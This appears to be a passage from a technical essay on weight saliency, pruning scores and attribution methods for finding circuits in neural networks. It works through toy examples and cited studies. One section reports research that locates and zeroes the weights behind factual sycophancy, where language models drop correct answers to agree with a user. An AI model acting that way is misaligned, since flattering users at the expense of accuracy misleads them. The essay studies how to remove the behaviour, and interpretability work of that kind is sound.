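The average gradient is exactly zero only if training minimises nothing but the loss. Most training also includes weight decay, which keeps weights small. With ordinary L2 weight decay, training minimises L + (λ/2) Σ w², where L is the average training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative of this whole expression is zero for every weight:

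∂L/∂w + λw = 0, and therefore −w · ∂L/∂w = λw²

The left side of the second equation is the predicted rise in the loss when the weight is deleted. At the minimum of the loss, this rise is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is nine times as large for a weight of 3 as for a weight of 1, whatever the two weights do in the network. Ranking weights by average signed saliency on the training data therefore gives the same order as ranking them by size, which needs no gradients.

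A result in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why. If training follows the gradient of the loss in very small steps, half the square of a weight grows at the rate −w · ∂L/∂w. The saliency therefore also measures how fast the loss gradient moves the weight away from zero. Weight decay shrinks that quantity, half the squared weight, at the rate λw², and the weight stops changing when the two rates are equal.

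The derivation is exact only under these conditions, but developers usually stop training a large language model before it reaches a minimum. They also commonly use AdamW, a training algorithm that divides each gradient by its recent typical size before applying weight decay. If a weight settles under AdamW, removing it is predicted to raise the loss by roughly λw² times its gradient's recent typical size, so the ranking no longer depends only on magnitude.

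### Removing the signs before averaging

A weight's average gradient can be zero even when its gradient on each example is not. Suppose a weight of 2 has a gradient of +3 on half the training examples and −3 on the other half. Its average saliency is zero, but it is 6 if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. The 2020 survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* attributes this argument to a 2016 paper by Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues, who therefore kept the first-order term that earlier methods had discarded.

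Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, square the saliency instead:

squared Taylor score = (w · g)²

Some pruning methods score a weight w by multiplying it by the gradient g of the loss with respect to w, squaring the product on each batch, and averaging over batches. When the average gradient is zero, the average of g² is the variance of the gradient, so the score is w² times that variance. If, in addition, each batch is a single example, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, and the model's predicted probabilities match the data, the variance equals the average second derivative h. The score is then w²h, twice the Optimal Brain Damage score, so it gives the same ranking using only first derivatives.

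Absolute and squared scores measure how strongly the individual losses respond to a weight, in either direction, but not whether the network would be worse on average without it. In the example with gradients of +3 and −3, the straight-line approximation predicts that deleting the weight will help on half the examples and hurt equally on the other half. The curvature of the loss makes the deletion harmful on balance, and the score reflects that curvature only indirectly, through the variance.

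Batch size also affects the ranking. Averaging the gradient over a batch of n independent examples before squaring divides the variance by n but leaves the square of the average unchanged. With large enough batches, the small average left by weight decay can dominate the ranking. The order of operations matters for the same reason, and is easy to get wrong. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common score for language models that averages the gradient over the whole dataset before taking the absolute value. On data where training has converged, gradients of opposite sign have already cancelled when the absolute value is taken.

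Taking absolute values doesn't help if the gradient is zero on every example. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, construct a network of four ReLU units that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Three of the units are needed and the fourth does nothing. The squared error is zero on every input, so every gradient is zero and the gradient-based scores don't distinguish the useless unit from the others.

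Mozer and Smolensky had encountered a milder form of the problem. They trained a network with two hidden units, one for a rule that covers 15 of the 16 possible inputs and one for the single exception. With squared error, the relevance scores were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which is the wrong order. The network had learned the exception last, so that example still had the largest error and dominated the gradient. With absolute error, whose gradient doesn't shrink as the output approaches the target, the scores were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

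In circuit analysis, the average gradient usually doesn't vanish, because training doesn't minimise the metrics used. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has no maximum that training could have reached, so its gradient is generally not zero, even averaged over many prompts. The average gradient of the loss on a narrow task is generally not zero either. If the task makes up 1% of the training data and a weight's average gradient there is 3, an average of about −0.03 on the other 99% cancels it. Signed weight saliency can therefore be informative on the task even when it is useless on the training data as a whole.

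### Scores that use no gradient

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest |w|. In the small network, it would delete A's first weight, which is 1, before B's weight, which is 3, even though deleting A's weight changes M by 4 and deleting B's changes it by only 1. Hassibi and Stork warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for a low error.

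Magnitude pruning nevertheless works well when a network has many weights to spare, especially if further training follows. Deshpande (2026), in *DADP*, compared it with SNIP on several small networks. At 80% and 90% sparsity on two image tasks, magnitude pruning was slightly more accurate (98.6% against 97.9%, and 85.6% against 84.7%). At 99% sparsity on a third image network, SNIP was ahead (71.4% against 66.4%). On a small language model that classified the sentiment of sentences, at 95% sparsity, SNIP kept 81.7% accuracy while magnitude pruning fell to 50.9%, about the level of guessing. Deshpande ran each comparison only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

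Size is a poorer guide in large language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these activations can contribute more than a large weight on a quiet input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) gives this as the reason for Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight by the size of its input:

Wanda score = |w| · ‖x‖

Here x lists the values of the weight's input over all tokens in a small set of sample texts, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The Wanda score follows from Optimal Brain Damage if the loss is the squared change in the layer's output. *SKIM* (2026) gives the second derivatives of that loss as 2XᵀX, where X holds all the layer's inputs. The diagonal entry for the weight is 2‖x‖², so its Optimal Brain Damage score is ½ · 2‖x‖² · w² = w²‖x‖², which is the square of its Wanda score. This estimate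 is exact for a single deletion, because removing the weight changes the layer's output by w times the weight's input at each token.

Wanda measures the change in a layer's output exactly but does not account for how later layers transform it. On the clean input of the small network, B's weight of 3 scores 3 and A's first weight scores 2, so Wanda also ranks them in the wrong order for M. Its scores reflect a particular behaviour only through the choice of sample texts.

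*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compared several of these products in a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The paper used each product as the score for choosing which channels (single input dimensions of an MLP's weight matrices) to remove, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The table shows the pruned model's results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

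| Channel score | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Activation | 58.2 |
| Gradient | 51.7 |
| Activation × gradient | 46.3 |
| Weight × gradient (SNIP) | 41.5 |
| Weight × activation | 33.7 |
| Weight | 25.9 |

Activation size alone did best, so a score that approximates the effect of deletion is not necessarily the best for choosing what to delete. The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. On HumanEval, a programming test, weight times activation scored 28.7 and SNIP scored 24.4.

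### Following a weight down to zero

The prediction for B's weight of 3 was bad because the gradient changes before the weight reaches zero. As the weight shrinks from 3 to 2, B's sum falls from 1 to 0 and the gradient of M stays at −1. Below 2, B is off and the gradient is 0. The average gradient from 3 to 0 is therefore −1/3, and (0 − 3) × (−1/3) = +1, the true change.

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, use this idea to prune image-recognition networks. They shrink all of a neuron's weights W together, multiplying them again and again by a factor μ slightly below 1, and recompute the gradient each time:

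SInGE score = Σₛ ‖μˢW‖ · ‖gradient at μˢW‖, with s running from 0 to S

With μ = 0.9, B's weight of 3 takes the values 3, 2.7, 2.43 and 2.187 before B switches off. The gradient has size 1 at each value, so the score is the sum of the four values, 10.3. Each step shrinks the weight by a tenth of its current value, so the estimated effect of the deletion is 0.1 times the score, or 1.03, close to the true effect of 1. The factor of 0.1 is the same for every neuron, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The score uses only sizes, so rises and falls in M along the path can't cancel, and the score doesn't show whether the deletion would raise or lower M.

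Yvinec and colleagues found that some neurons' gradients grow considerably as their weights shrink, so a neuron that looks safe to delete at first may not be. They compared scores on a network that classifies small photographs with 93.46% accuracy. The results below are without fine-tuning.

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
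| Gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Magnitude × gradient | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| SInGE | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

Most of the gain at 75% and 85% comes from combining the two factors. Following the path to zero makes little difference there, but at 90% the network works with it and guesses among ten classes without it. The third row multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the gradient, so it isn't quite w · g for a whole neuron.

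### Finding a behaviour in a language model's weights

Recent work uses saliency to locate the weights behind a particular behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected 512 examples for each model in which it gave in to the user. With ℓ as the loss on the words of the sycophantic response, they scored every weight in two ways:

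- The pruning score is the average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w over these examples. A high value predicts that deleting the weight will make the sycophantic response less likely.
- The preservation score is the average absolute value of the same product on neutral questions and general instructions, where any change is unwelcome.

They protected the weights with the highest preservation scores in each matrix, then zeroed the 1,000 unprotected weights with the highest pruning scores, about one weight in ten million. Sycophancy fell on new questions, on a dataset not used to select the weights, and under new kinds of user pressure. Performance on general tasks stayed close to the original model's. As a control, they zeroed random weights of similar size in the same matrices.

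The pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, even though the data used to select the weights included none of these sources. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from such sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The top of the ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the weights it finds are not specific to sycophancy.

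The selection method comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Its advantage over attribution patching, according to the paper, is that the researcher doesn't have to choose a token position or a counterfactual activation. However, the preservation set partly replaces the counterfactual. Comparing a prompt with a corrupted version cancels whatever the two share, whereas deleting a weight removes all its effects on every input. Without the preservation set, the highest scores could go to weights that the model needs to produce any text at all.

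Datta and colleagues ranked weights by the same product, −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, but without a preservation set. Deleting about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B, about half a millionth of the model's weights, brought its accuracy close to zero on most of their programming, mathematics and common-sense tests. Deleting the same number of weights ranked by value or gradient alone did damage more slowly. After similar deletions, Qwen3-4B answered a mathematics problem by endlessly repeating the name "Greg".

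Their experiment also casts doubt on the sign of the score. Deleting the weights with the highest scores should raise the loss, and deleting those with the lowest scores should lower it, but deleting either set made the model collapse. A large score of either sign thus marked weights the model needed, even when the linear approximation predicted an improvement. The test measured accuracy after joint deletions, not the loss after each one, so interactions between the deleted weights may partly explain the collapse.

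Exact deletion avoids the linear approximation and is feasible when a researcher wants to examine only a few weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models in which most weights are zero. The method runs the model on the same text before and after setting one nonzero weight to zero, then computes the KL divergence between the two predictions at every token. A first-order score based on this metric would be zero for every weight, but the divergence after an exact deletion shows where in the text the weight affects the model's predictions.

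## When do weight scores add up to a component's attribution score?

Deleting every weight that leads out of a neuron has the same effect as setting the neuron's activation to zero. The neuron's attribution score against zero and the saliencies of those weights are therefore first-order estimates of the same change. If the researcher keeps the signs of the saliencies and adds them up over all of those weights, the total is the attribution score with its sign reversed.

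### Outgoing weights

Let a be a neuron's activation and v₁, v₂, … its outgoing weights. Each weight multiplies a and adds the result to one of the sums s₁, s₂, …, which later parts of the network take as input. In GPT-2 small, these sums are the 768 entries of the residual stream. If vₖ rises slightly, sₖ rises by a times as much, so the chain rule gives

∂M/∂vₖ = a · ∂M/∂sₖ

Multiplying both sides by vₖ gives the weight's saliency. The total over all outgoing weights is

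Σ vₖ · ∂M/∂vₖ = a · Σ vₖ · ∂M/∂sₖ = a · ∂M/∂a

The last step holds because a affects M only through these sums, and each sum rises by vₖ when a rises by 1. The neuron's attribution score against zero is (0 − a) · ∂M/∂a, which is the same number with the opposite sign. This is true for any activation function.

In the small network, where M = 2A − B + C, the outgoing weights are 2, −1 and 1. Their gradients on the clean input are the units' activations, 3, 1 and 4. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives saliencies of 6, −1 and 4. The attribution scores against zero are −6, 1 and −4.

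The same derivation applies to attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at each token, and its 49,152 output weights turn them into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The saliencies of these weights add up to the head's output times the gradient, summed over the vector's entries and over all tokens.

### Incoming weights

A neuron first computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a bias, and then applies an activation function φ, so a = φ(z). The gradient for an incoming weight is its input times ∂M/∂z, and the gradient for the bias is ∂M/∂z itself. Adding up the saliencies of the incoming weights and the bias therefore gives

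z · ∂M/∂z = z · φ′(z) · ∂M/∂a

The outgoing total was φ(z) · ∂M/∂a. The two totals are equal whenever φ(z) = z · φ′(z), and functions with this property are called homogeneous. ReLU is homogeneous because both sides equal z when z is positive and zero when z is negative. Tanaka and colleagues prove this equality as their first theorem. It holds at any point in training and for any number computed from the network's output, such as a loss or a logit difference.

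The small network uses ReLU and has no biases, so its incoming saliencies should also add up to the attribution scores.

| Unit | Saliencies of incoming weights | Signed sum | Attribution score against zero | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| B | 2, −3 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| C | 0, 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Weight scores add up to the component's attribution score even for B, where the saliency of the weight of 3 overestimates the effect of deleting that weight. When both of B's weights shrink to zero together, B's sum falls straight from 1 to 0 without becoming negative, so the two predictions, −2 and +3, add up to the true effect of deleting both weights, +1. The true effects of deleting each weight separately, −2 and +1, add up to −1, which has the wrong sign. A sum of first-order estimates can therefore be more accurate for a whole component than a sum of exact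 single-weight effects.

If a component has a bias, the sum must include the bias's saliency to match the component's attribution score. If A had a bias of −1, its activation would fall from 3 to 2. Its two weights would still have saliencies of 4 and 2, and the bias would have a saliency of −1 × 2 = −2. The three saliencies would add up to 4, which equals A's activation times its gradient (2 × 2), but the weights alone would give 6. This is easy to overlook because pruning methods often score only weights. Tanaka and colleagues, for example, did not prune biases in their experiments.

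### One gate for a whole component

The derivative of M with respect to Mozer and Smolensky's gate is a · ∂M/∂a, so this single derivative gives the same result as adding up the scores of all the outgoing weights.

Molchanov and colleagues use the same kind of gate to prune filters, which are the units of an image-recognition network. They show that the squared derivative of a gate equals the squared signed sum of saliencies over the weights just before it:

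(∂E/∂gate)² = (Σ w · ∂E/∂w)²

E is the loss, and the paper calls the right side the group contribution. A gate also accounts for the bias because it multiplies the filter's whole output.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate ξ on each attention head of a transformer. They define the importance of head h as

Iₕ = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξₕ| = average over examples of |outputₕ · ∂L/∂outputₕ|

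L is the loss on one example. Before averaging over examples, this expression is the absolute value of the head's attribution score, with zero as the baseline and the loss as the metric. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial to keep scores from different examples from cancelling in the average.

The head's attention pattern affects the gate only through the head's output. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that a head focused on a few tokens and one that attends widely can therefore get similar scores if their outputs are similar. The paper treats this as a shortcoming and adds a measure of how spread out the attention is. But similar scores make sense for predicting the effect of removing a head, because removal affects the rest of the model only through the head's output.

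### Taking absolute values too early

Michel and colleagues sum within a head and then take the absolute value. Ancona and colleagues describe the same order for the channels of an image network. SNIP, however, takes the absolute value of each weight's saliency, so the signs are already gone when someone adds up SNIP scores to rank components.

Summing absolute values instead of signed saliencies changes the ranking in the small network. The units rank A (6), C (4), B (1) by the size of their signed sums, and A (6), B (5), C (4) by the sum of absolute values. B moves from last to second because its two saliencies, 2 and −3, nearly cancel in the signed sum.

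The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, and the two are equal only if no saliencies have opposite signs. The gap tends to grow with the number of weights. Suppose a neuron has 768 incoming weights whose saliencies all have the same size s and random signs. The absolute values add up to 768s, but the signed sum typically has a magnitude of about 28s, because a sum of terms with random signs grows with the square root of the number of terms. Real saliencies are less random than this, but when a neuron has hundreds of weights, many of their saliencies can still cancel. This cancellation is the main reason SNIP-style totals and attribution scores rank components differently.

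The absolute total is the largest change in M that the first-order estimate allows if each weight can independently grow or shrink by up to 100%. It therefore measures how sensitive M is to changes in a component's individual connections, whereas the signed sum estimates how M changes when all of them are removed.

The absolute total also depends on how the network is written down. Suppose two separate weights of 5 and −2 replaced B's weight of 3 and received the same input. B would compute the same output, and its signed sum would still be −1, but its absolute total would rise from 5 to 9 and B would rank above A. Similarly, in a transformer whose normalisation only divides the residual stream by its length, rotating the stream's axes and adjusting all the weights to match changes the absolute totals but not the model's outputs or the signed sums.

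Squaring each saliency before adding has a similar effect. In the small network, the sums of squares are 20 for A, 13 for B and 16 for C, while the group contributions are 36, 1 and 16. The order happens to be the same, but B is now close behind C.

Molchanov and colleagues nevertheless sum the individual squares when they score weights directly. They found that the group contribution correlated poorly with the measured effect of deletion for large groups, because the average gradient of the loss is close to zero at convergence. The metrics used in circuit analysis mostly avoid this problem.

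The group contribution worked better when computed with gates. The test was to delete filters one at a time from three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measure the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this measured effect, averaged over layers.

| Network | Squared gate derivative | Sum of squared weight saliencies |
|---|---|---|
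| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.740 |
| VGG11 | 0.974 | 0.627 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.836 |

The gates did better in all three networks, though only slightly in the third. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of squaring and adding, because the gates came after a normalisation step and so also captured that step's scale and shift.

### GELU and other smooth activation functions

GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is not homogeneous, so the scores of a neuron's incoming weights and the scores of its outgoing weights add up to different totals. The table gives both totals per unit of ∂M/∂a.

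| Weighted sum z | Incoming total, z · φ′(z) | Outgoing total, φ(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| −1 | 0.083 | −0.159 |

When GELU's input is 1, the incoming total is 29% larger than the outgoing total. When the input is −1, the totals have opposite signs, so one implies that the neuron raises M and the other that it lowers M. Yet deleting all the incoming weights and the bias has exactly the same effect as deleting all the outgoing weights, because GELU outputs zero when its input is zero. The incoming total is the less direct estimate of that effect because it also replaces the activation function with a straight line. Researchers who want a GELU neuron's zero-baseline attribution score should therefore add up the scores of its outgoing weights.

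Some activation functions don't output zero when their input is zero. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when all its incoming weights and its bias are zero, so deleting them leaves a constant output, while deleting the outgoing weights removes the unit's contribution entirely. The total score of the incoming weights and bias therefore predicts the effect of a different intervention than the total score of the outgoing weights.

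Under RelP's rule for activation functions, which holds GELU's factor φ(z)/z constant, the incoming weight scores again add up to the component's attribution score. Their total is z · (φ(z)/z) · ∂M/∂a, which equals φ(z) · ∂M/∂a.

### Counting a unit several times

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has three sets of weights instead of two. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) treats them as one group, because removing a neuron means removing all three:

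- The gate weights compute a number p from the residual stream.
- The up weights compute another number q from the same stream.
- The down weights multiply the neuron's activation, h = SiLU(p) · q, and add the result to the stream.

SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. The down weights are the outgoing weights, so their saliencies add up to h · ∂M/∂h, the full zero-baseline score with its sign reversed. The up weights' saliencies have the same total because h is proportional to q, so shrinking q to zero is equivalent to shrinking h to zero, even to first order. The gate weights' saliencies add up to h · ∂M/∂h multiplied by 1 + p · (1 − σ(p)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The next table gives each total as a multiple of h · ∂M/∂h.

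| Gate input p | Gate weights | Up weights | Down weights | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 3.27 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 2.27 |
| −3 | −1.86 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

Adding up all the weight scores therefore counts some neurons about three times and others hardly at all, so dividing by three doesn't fix the ranking. *LLM-Pruner*, a 2023 method for removing whole structures from language models, can score a group by the sum, product or maximum of its coupled parts' scores, or by the score of the last part alone. The paper justifies using only the last part by noting that deleting it erases everything the group has computed. In a gated MLP, the last part is the down weights, so this option gives the zero-baseline attribution score if the saliencies keep their signs.

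*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the double counting with RelP's rules, which hold SiLU's factor σ(p) constant and halve the gradient wherever two signals multiply. The gate weights and the up weights then each receive half of the neuron's score, so their combined score matches that of the down weights.

An attention head has query, key, value and output weights. The output weights' scores add up to the head's full score, and so do the value weights' scores, because the head's output is proportional to its values when the attention pattern stays fixed. Both totals must include any biases that belong to the head. The query and key weights affect only the attention pattern. Setting all the query weights and biases to zero would make the head attend equally to every token it can see, so the total of their scores estimates how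 much M depends on the head's choice of tokens. The key weights' scores have the same total, because each raw attention score is a product of a query and a key.

If a head attends almost entirely to one token, the gradient through its softmax is nearly zero, so the query and key totals are close to zero, however much M depends on what the head copies. Adding up all four sets gives twice the head's score plus twice the term for the attention pattern. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) also find the attention-pattern term when they multiply a head's inputs by their gradients, and their total differs from the score of the head's output by twice that term. They remove it by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass.

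Some head scores combine the weight matrices in a way that has no such relation to deletion. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) multiplies the lengths of three gradients, those for the query, key and value weights, and prunes the head with the lowest product. The weights don't appear in the formula, so it does not approximate setting anything to zero. Because the score is a product, a head whose attention has saturated can score near zero even when its output is essential.

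### Normalisation and totals of zero

Before a transformer computes its logits, it normalises the residual stream, which removes the stream's overall size. Doubling the whole stream therefore leaves M unchanged, apart from a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. If r is the final stream, M(c · r) is the same for every positive c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero:

r · ∂M/∂r = 0

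The stream r is the sum of the outputs of the embedding and the components. If we multiply each output by the gradient at the end of the stream, which counts only direct contributions, the products add up to almost zero, because the positive and negative contributions have nearly the same total size. Ali and colleagues show that, for the layer normalisation that GPT-2 uses, the fraction of the total that remains is exactly ε / (ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this is about a thousandth of a percent.

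For example, suppose one component writes (3, 0) to a two-entry stream and another writes (0, 4). The model divides the sum (3, 4) by its length, 5, and M is the first entry of the result, 0.6.

| Component's output | Output × ordinary gradient | Output × gradient with the divisor held constant | True change in M if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.384 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| (0, 4) | −0.384 | 0 | +0.4 |
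| **Total** | **0** | **0.6** | |

With the ordinary gradient, the two components have scores of equal size, though only the first writes to the entry that determines M. The second affects M only by making the stream longer. Holding the divisor constant, as Ali and colleagues also propose, makes the contributions add up to M. The first component's score is then exact, but the second's does not reflect the rise in M when that component is removed.

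Normalisation can also make a single unit's incoming total zero. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, divides each unit's weighted sum by its spread over a batch of examples. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights then changes nothing, so their saliencies add up to zero. Tanaka and colleagues point out that this holds for every such unit, so the incoming total cannot distinguish an important unit from a useless one, although the outgoing total still can.

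Molchanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they placed their gates. In ResNet-18, a smaller image network, their scores for the first convolution in each block had a rank correlation of 0.955 with the measured importance when the gates came after the batch normalisation, but only 0.275 when they came before it. The second convolution's gates stayed in the same place, and its correlation was 0.811 both times. Using each example's gradient separately, instead of averaging over a batch, raised the correlation for the gates before the normalisation to 0.642. This fits the explanation, because the saliencies have to cancel over the whole batch but not on each example.

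### One weight, many tokens

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a weight adds up its effects at all of them. The sum of a neuron's outgoing saliencies is then

Σ v · ∂M/∂v = sum over tokens t of aₜ · ∂M/∂aₜ

where aₜ is the neuron's activation at token t. Opposite contributions at different tokens cancel in this total, and no way of combining the weights' saliencies afterwards can recover them. The researcher would have to store the products for each token before the backward pass adds them up, and multiplying the activation by its gradient is simpler. Arora and colleagues do this, and treat the same neuron at two tokens as two separate parts of the circuit.

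The same problem arises in image networks, which apply a small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* scores kernels in two ways. One averages |w · ∂f/∂w| over the kernel's weights, and the other averages |a · ∂f/∂a| over the positions in the kernel's output, where f is the feature that the circuit should preserve. Plain sums of the signed terms would be equal, since the output is proportional to the weights. With absolute values, the scores can differ. The weight score combines positions before taking absolute values, so contributions from different positions can cancel, but those from different weights can't. The activation score combines weights first, so only contributions from different weights can cancel. An activation score can therefore also take absolute values too early, before positions are combined.

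### What a counterfactual baseline needs

All the matches so far are with attribution scores against zero, the baseline built into weight saliency. To get a score against the corrupted input, we need to look inside the weight's gradient. If a weight w multiplies an input x and adds the result to a sum s, then ∂M/∂w = x · ∂M/∂s, so

saliency = w · x · ∂M/∂s

Deshpande prunes weights by the size of x · ∂M/∂s alone, with the loss in place of M, which omits the factor w. With all three factors, the saliency is the score of an edge: it is what the connection carries, w · x, times the gradient at the other end. To change the baseline from zero to the corrupted input, whose value here is x′, we replace the input with a difference:

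edge score = w · (x′ − x) · ∂M/∂s

This is edge attribution patching for a connection that consists of one weight. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, defines the difference as clean minus corrupted, which reverses the sign. In the small network, the formula gives the same edge scores as before, and the scores of the edges into each unit add up to that unit's attribution score against the corrupted input.

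The scores of a unit's outgoing edges always add up to the unit's attribution score, for the same reason as before. The incoming edge scores add up to it only if the activation function is a straight line between the two inputs, which is a stricter condition than homogeneity. If the corrupted input were (4, 1) instead, B's sum would fall from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0. The incoming edge scores would then add up to a predicted change in M of (−1 − 1) × (−1) = +2, but B's attribution score would be (0 − 1) × (−1) = +1. With zero as the baseline, ReLU causes no mismatch because the straight line from z to zero never crosses the kink. A counterfactual sum doesn't need the biases, though, because they are the same on both inputs and cancel.

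Two neurons in a transformer usually have no single weight between them. The first writes a vector to the residual stream and the second takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, so the effective weight is the dot product of the two vectors. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, scores an edge between two features as the first feature's activation times a virtual weight of this kind, which also includes the gradient along the path between them. This score measures the activation against a baseline of zero. Arora and colleagues do the same for neurons when they have only one prompt, multiplying the activation by the gradient. When they have a matched pair of prompts, they multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient instead.

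The effect an edge score measures depends on which paths are blocked. Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at the MLPs between the two neurons, so the score includes only the first neuron's direct effect on the second. Without this blocking, the score also includes effects that pass through other neurons. *ADAG* (2026) blocks these MLPs too, and interprets the score as how much of the second neuron's activation came from the first.

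### Equal totals in every layer

In a ReLU network without biases, the saliencies of each unit's incoming weights add up to the same total as those of its outgoing weights, so every layer of weights has the same total saliency. Tanaka and colleagues' second theorem states that this total is the same for any set of weights that exactly separates the inputs from the outputs. It equals the sum of each input times its gradient, and also the sum of each output times its gradient.

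The small network has a total of 9 at every stage. The scores of the six incoming weights sum to 6 − 1 + 4 = 9, and so do those of the three outgoing weights. M has a gradient of 3 with respect to each input, so the input scores sum to 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9. The output M is also 9. If the network had biases, the totals would still be equal as long as each layer's total included the saliencies of the biases in that layer and all later layers.

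The incoming and outgoing weights have the same total saliency, but there are twice as many incoming weights, so their average is 9/6 = 1.5, compared with 9/3 = 3 for the outgoing ones. In a real network, one layer might have a million weights and another 10,000, so the average would be 100 times lower in the larger layer. If the scores within each layer are roughly equal, a researcher who ranks all the weights together and keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores will keep the small layer and delete the large one entirely, which Tanaka and colleagues call layer collapse. No signal can then get through the network, and further training can't repair it.

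In VGG-16 and other image networks pruned before training, SNIP pruned the largest layer most heavily, and accuracy dropped suddenly once a layer was empty. The theorem covers signed saliencies and SNIP uses absolute values, but SNIP's measured average scores had nearly the same inverse relation to layer size. The relation also persisted in networks with batch normalisation, where the theorem doesn't hold.

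Their solution is to prune in many small rounds and recompute the scores each time. As a layer shrinks, its fixed total is shared among fewer weights, so the remaining ones move up the ranking. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this prevents any avoidable collapse if the scores are positive, every layer has the same total, and each round deletes weights whose scores add up to less than that total. Emptying a layer would mean deleting its whole total in one round. SNIP collapsed later when they ran it in rounds, but still long before the theoretical limit of one weight per layer.

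Their own method, SynFlow, meets these conditions by using a different metric. It makes every weight positive, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. It then scores each weight by its saliency for this sum, without any data. In 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, SynFlow was the most accurate method once fewer than about 3% of the weights remained, but SNIP was sometimes better with milder pruning.

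However, SynFlow's scores don't help find the units behind a behaviour. In the small network, A, B and C each get a total of 4, because the method removes the weights' signs and replaces the input. Avoiding layer collapse requires keeping a sensible number of weights in each layer, regardless of what those weights do.

Circuits can also lose their connection to the output. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* ranked kernels by activation times gradient in a version of AlexNet, an early image network. When it kept 1% of the kernels, 5.7% of the circuits had no remaining path from the image to the feature, and this rose to 80.7% when it kept 0.1%. Deshpande notes that a unit that loses all its outgoing weights also drops out of later rankings, because no gradient reaches it, so its incoming weights all score zero.

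A common remedy is to rescale the scores within each layer before ranking them together. Michel and colleagues divide each head's importance score by the Euclidean norm of the scores in its layer. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* tried rescaling each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1. When 10% of kernels were kept, circuits chosen by the original scores contained almost all the first-layer kernels, while those chosen by the rescaled scores contained only 35% to 60%. Rescaling preserved some features better and others worse. It removes differences that come only from the size of a layer, but it also removes real ones, such as when a feature depends most on the first layer.

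## Which scores find the right components when they are tested?

Two scores can produce similar rankings and still both put the wrong components first. The most direct way to check a score is to apply it to a behaviour whose circuit researchers have already traced by hand, and see whether it ranks the edges in that circuit near the top.

### Recovering circuits that people had already found

Conmy and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 on five known circuits. Two were in the language model GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification and one for the greater-than task. A third, in a four-layer language model, completes the documentation ("docstring") of a Python function. The other two were in tiny transformers compiled with Tracr, one that computes the proportion of x's so far in its input and one that reverses a list.

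Their own method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), doesn't score all the edges in advance. It removes them one at a time and measures each removal exactly:

1. Start with the full network as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the component nearest the output and go through the edges that lead into it.
3. For each edge, replace its activation with the corrupted one, leaving all earlier removals in place. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.
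4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Move on to the next component towards the input, and stop when every edge has had its turn.

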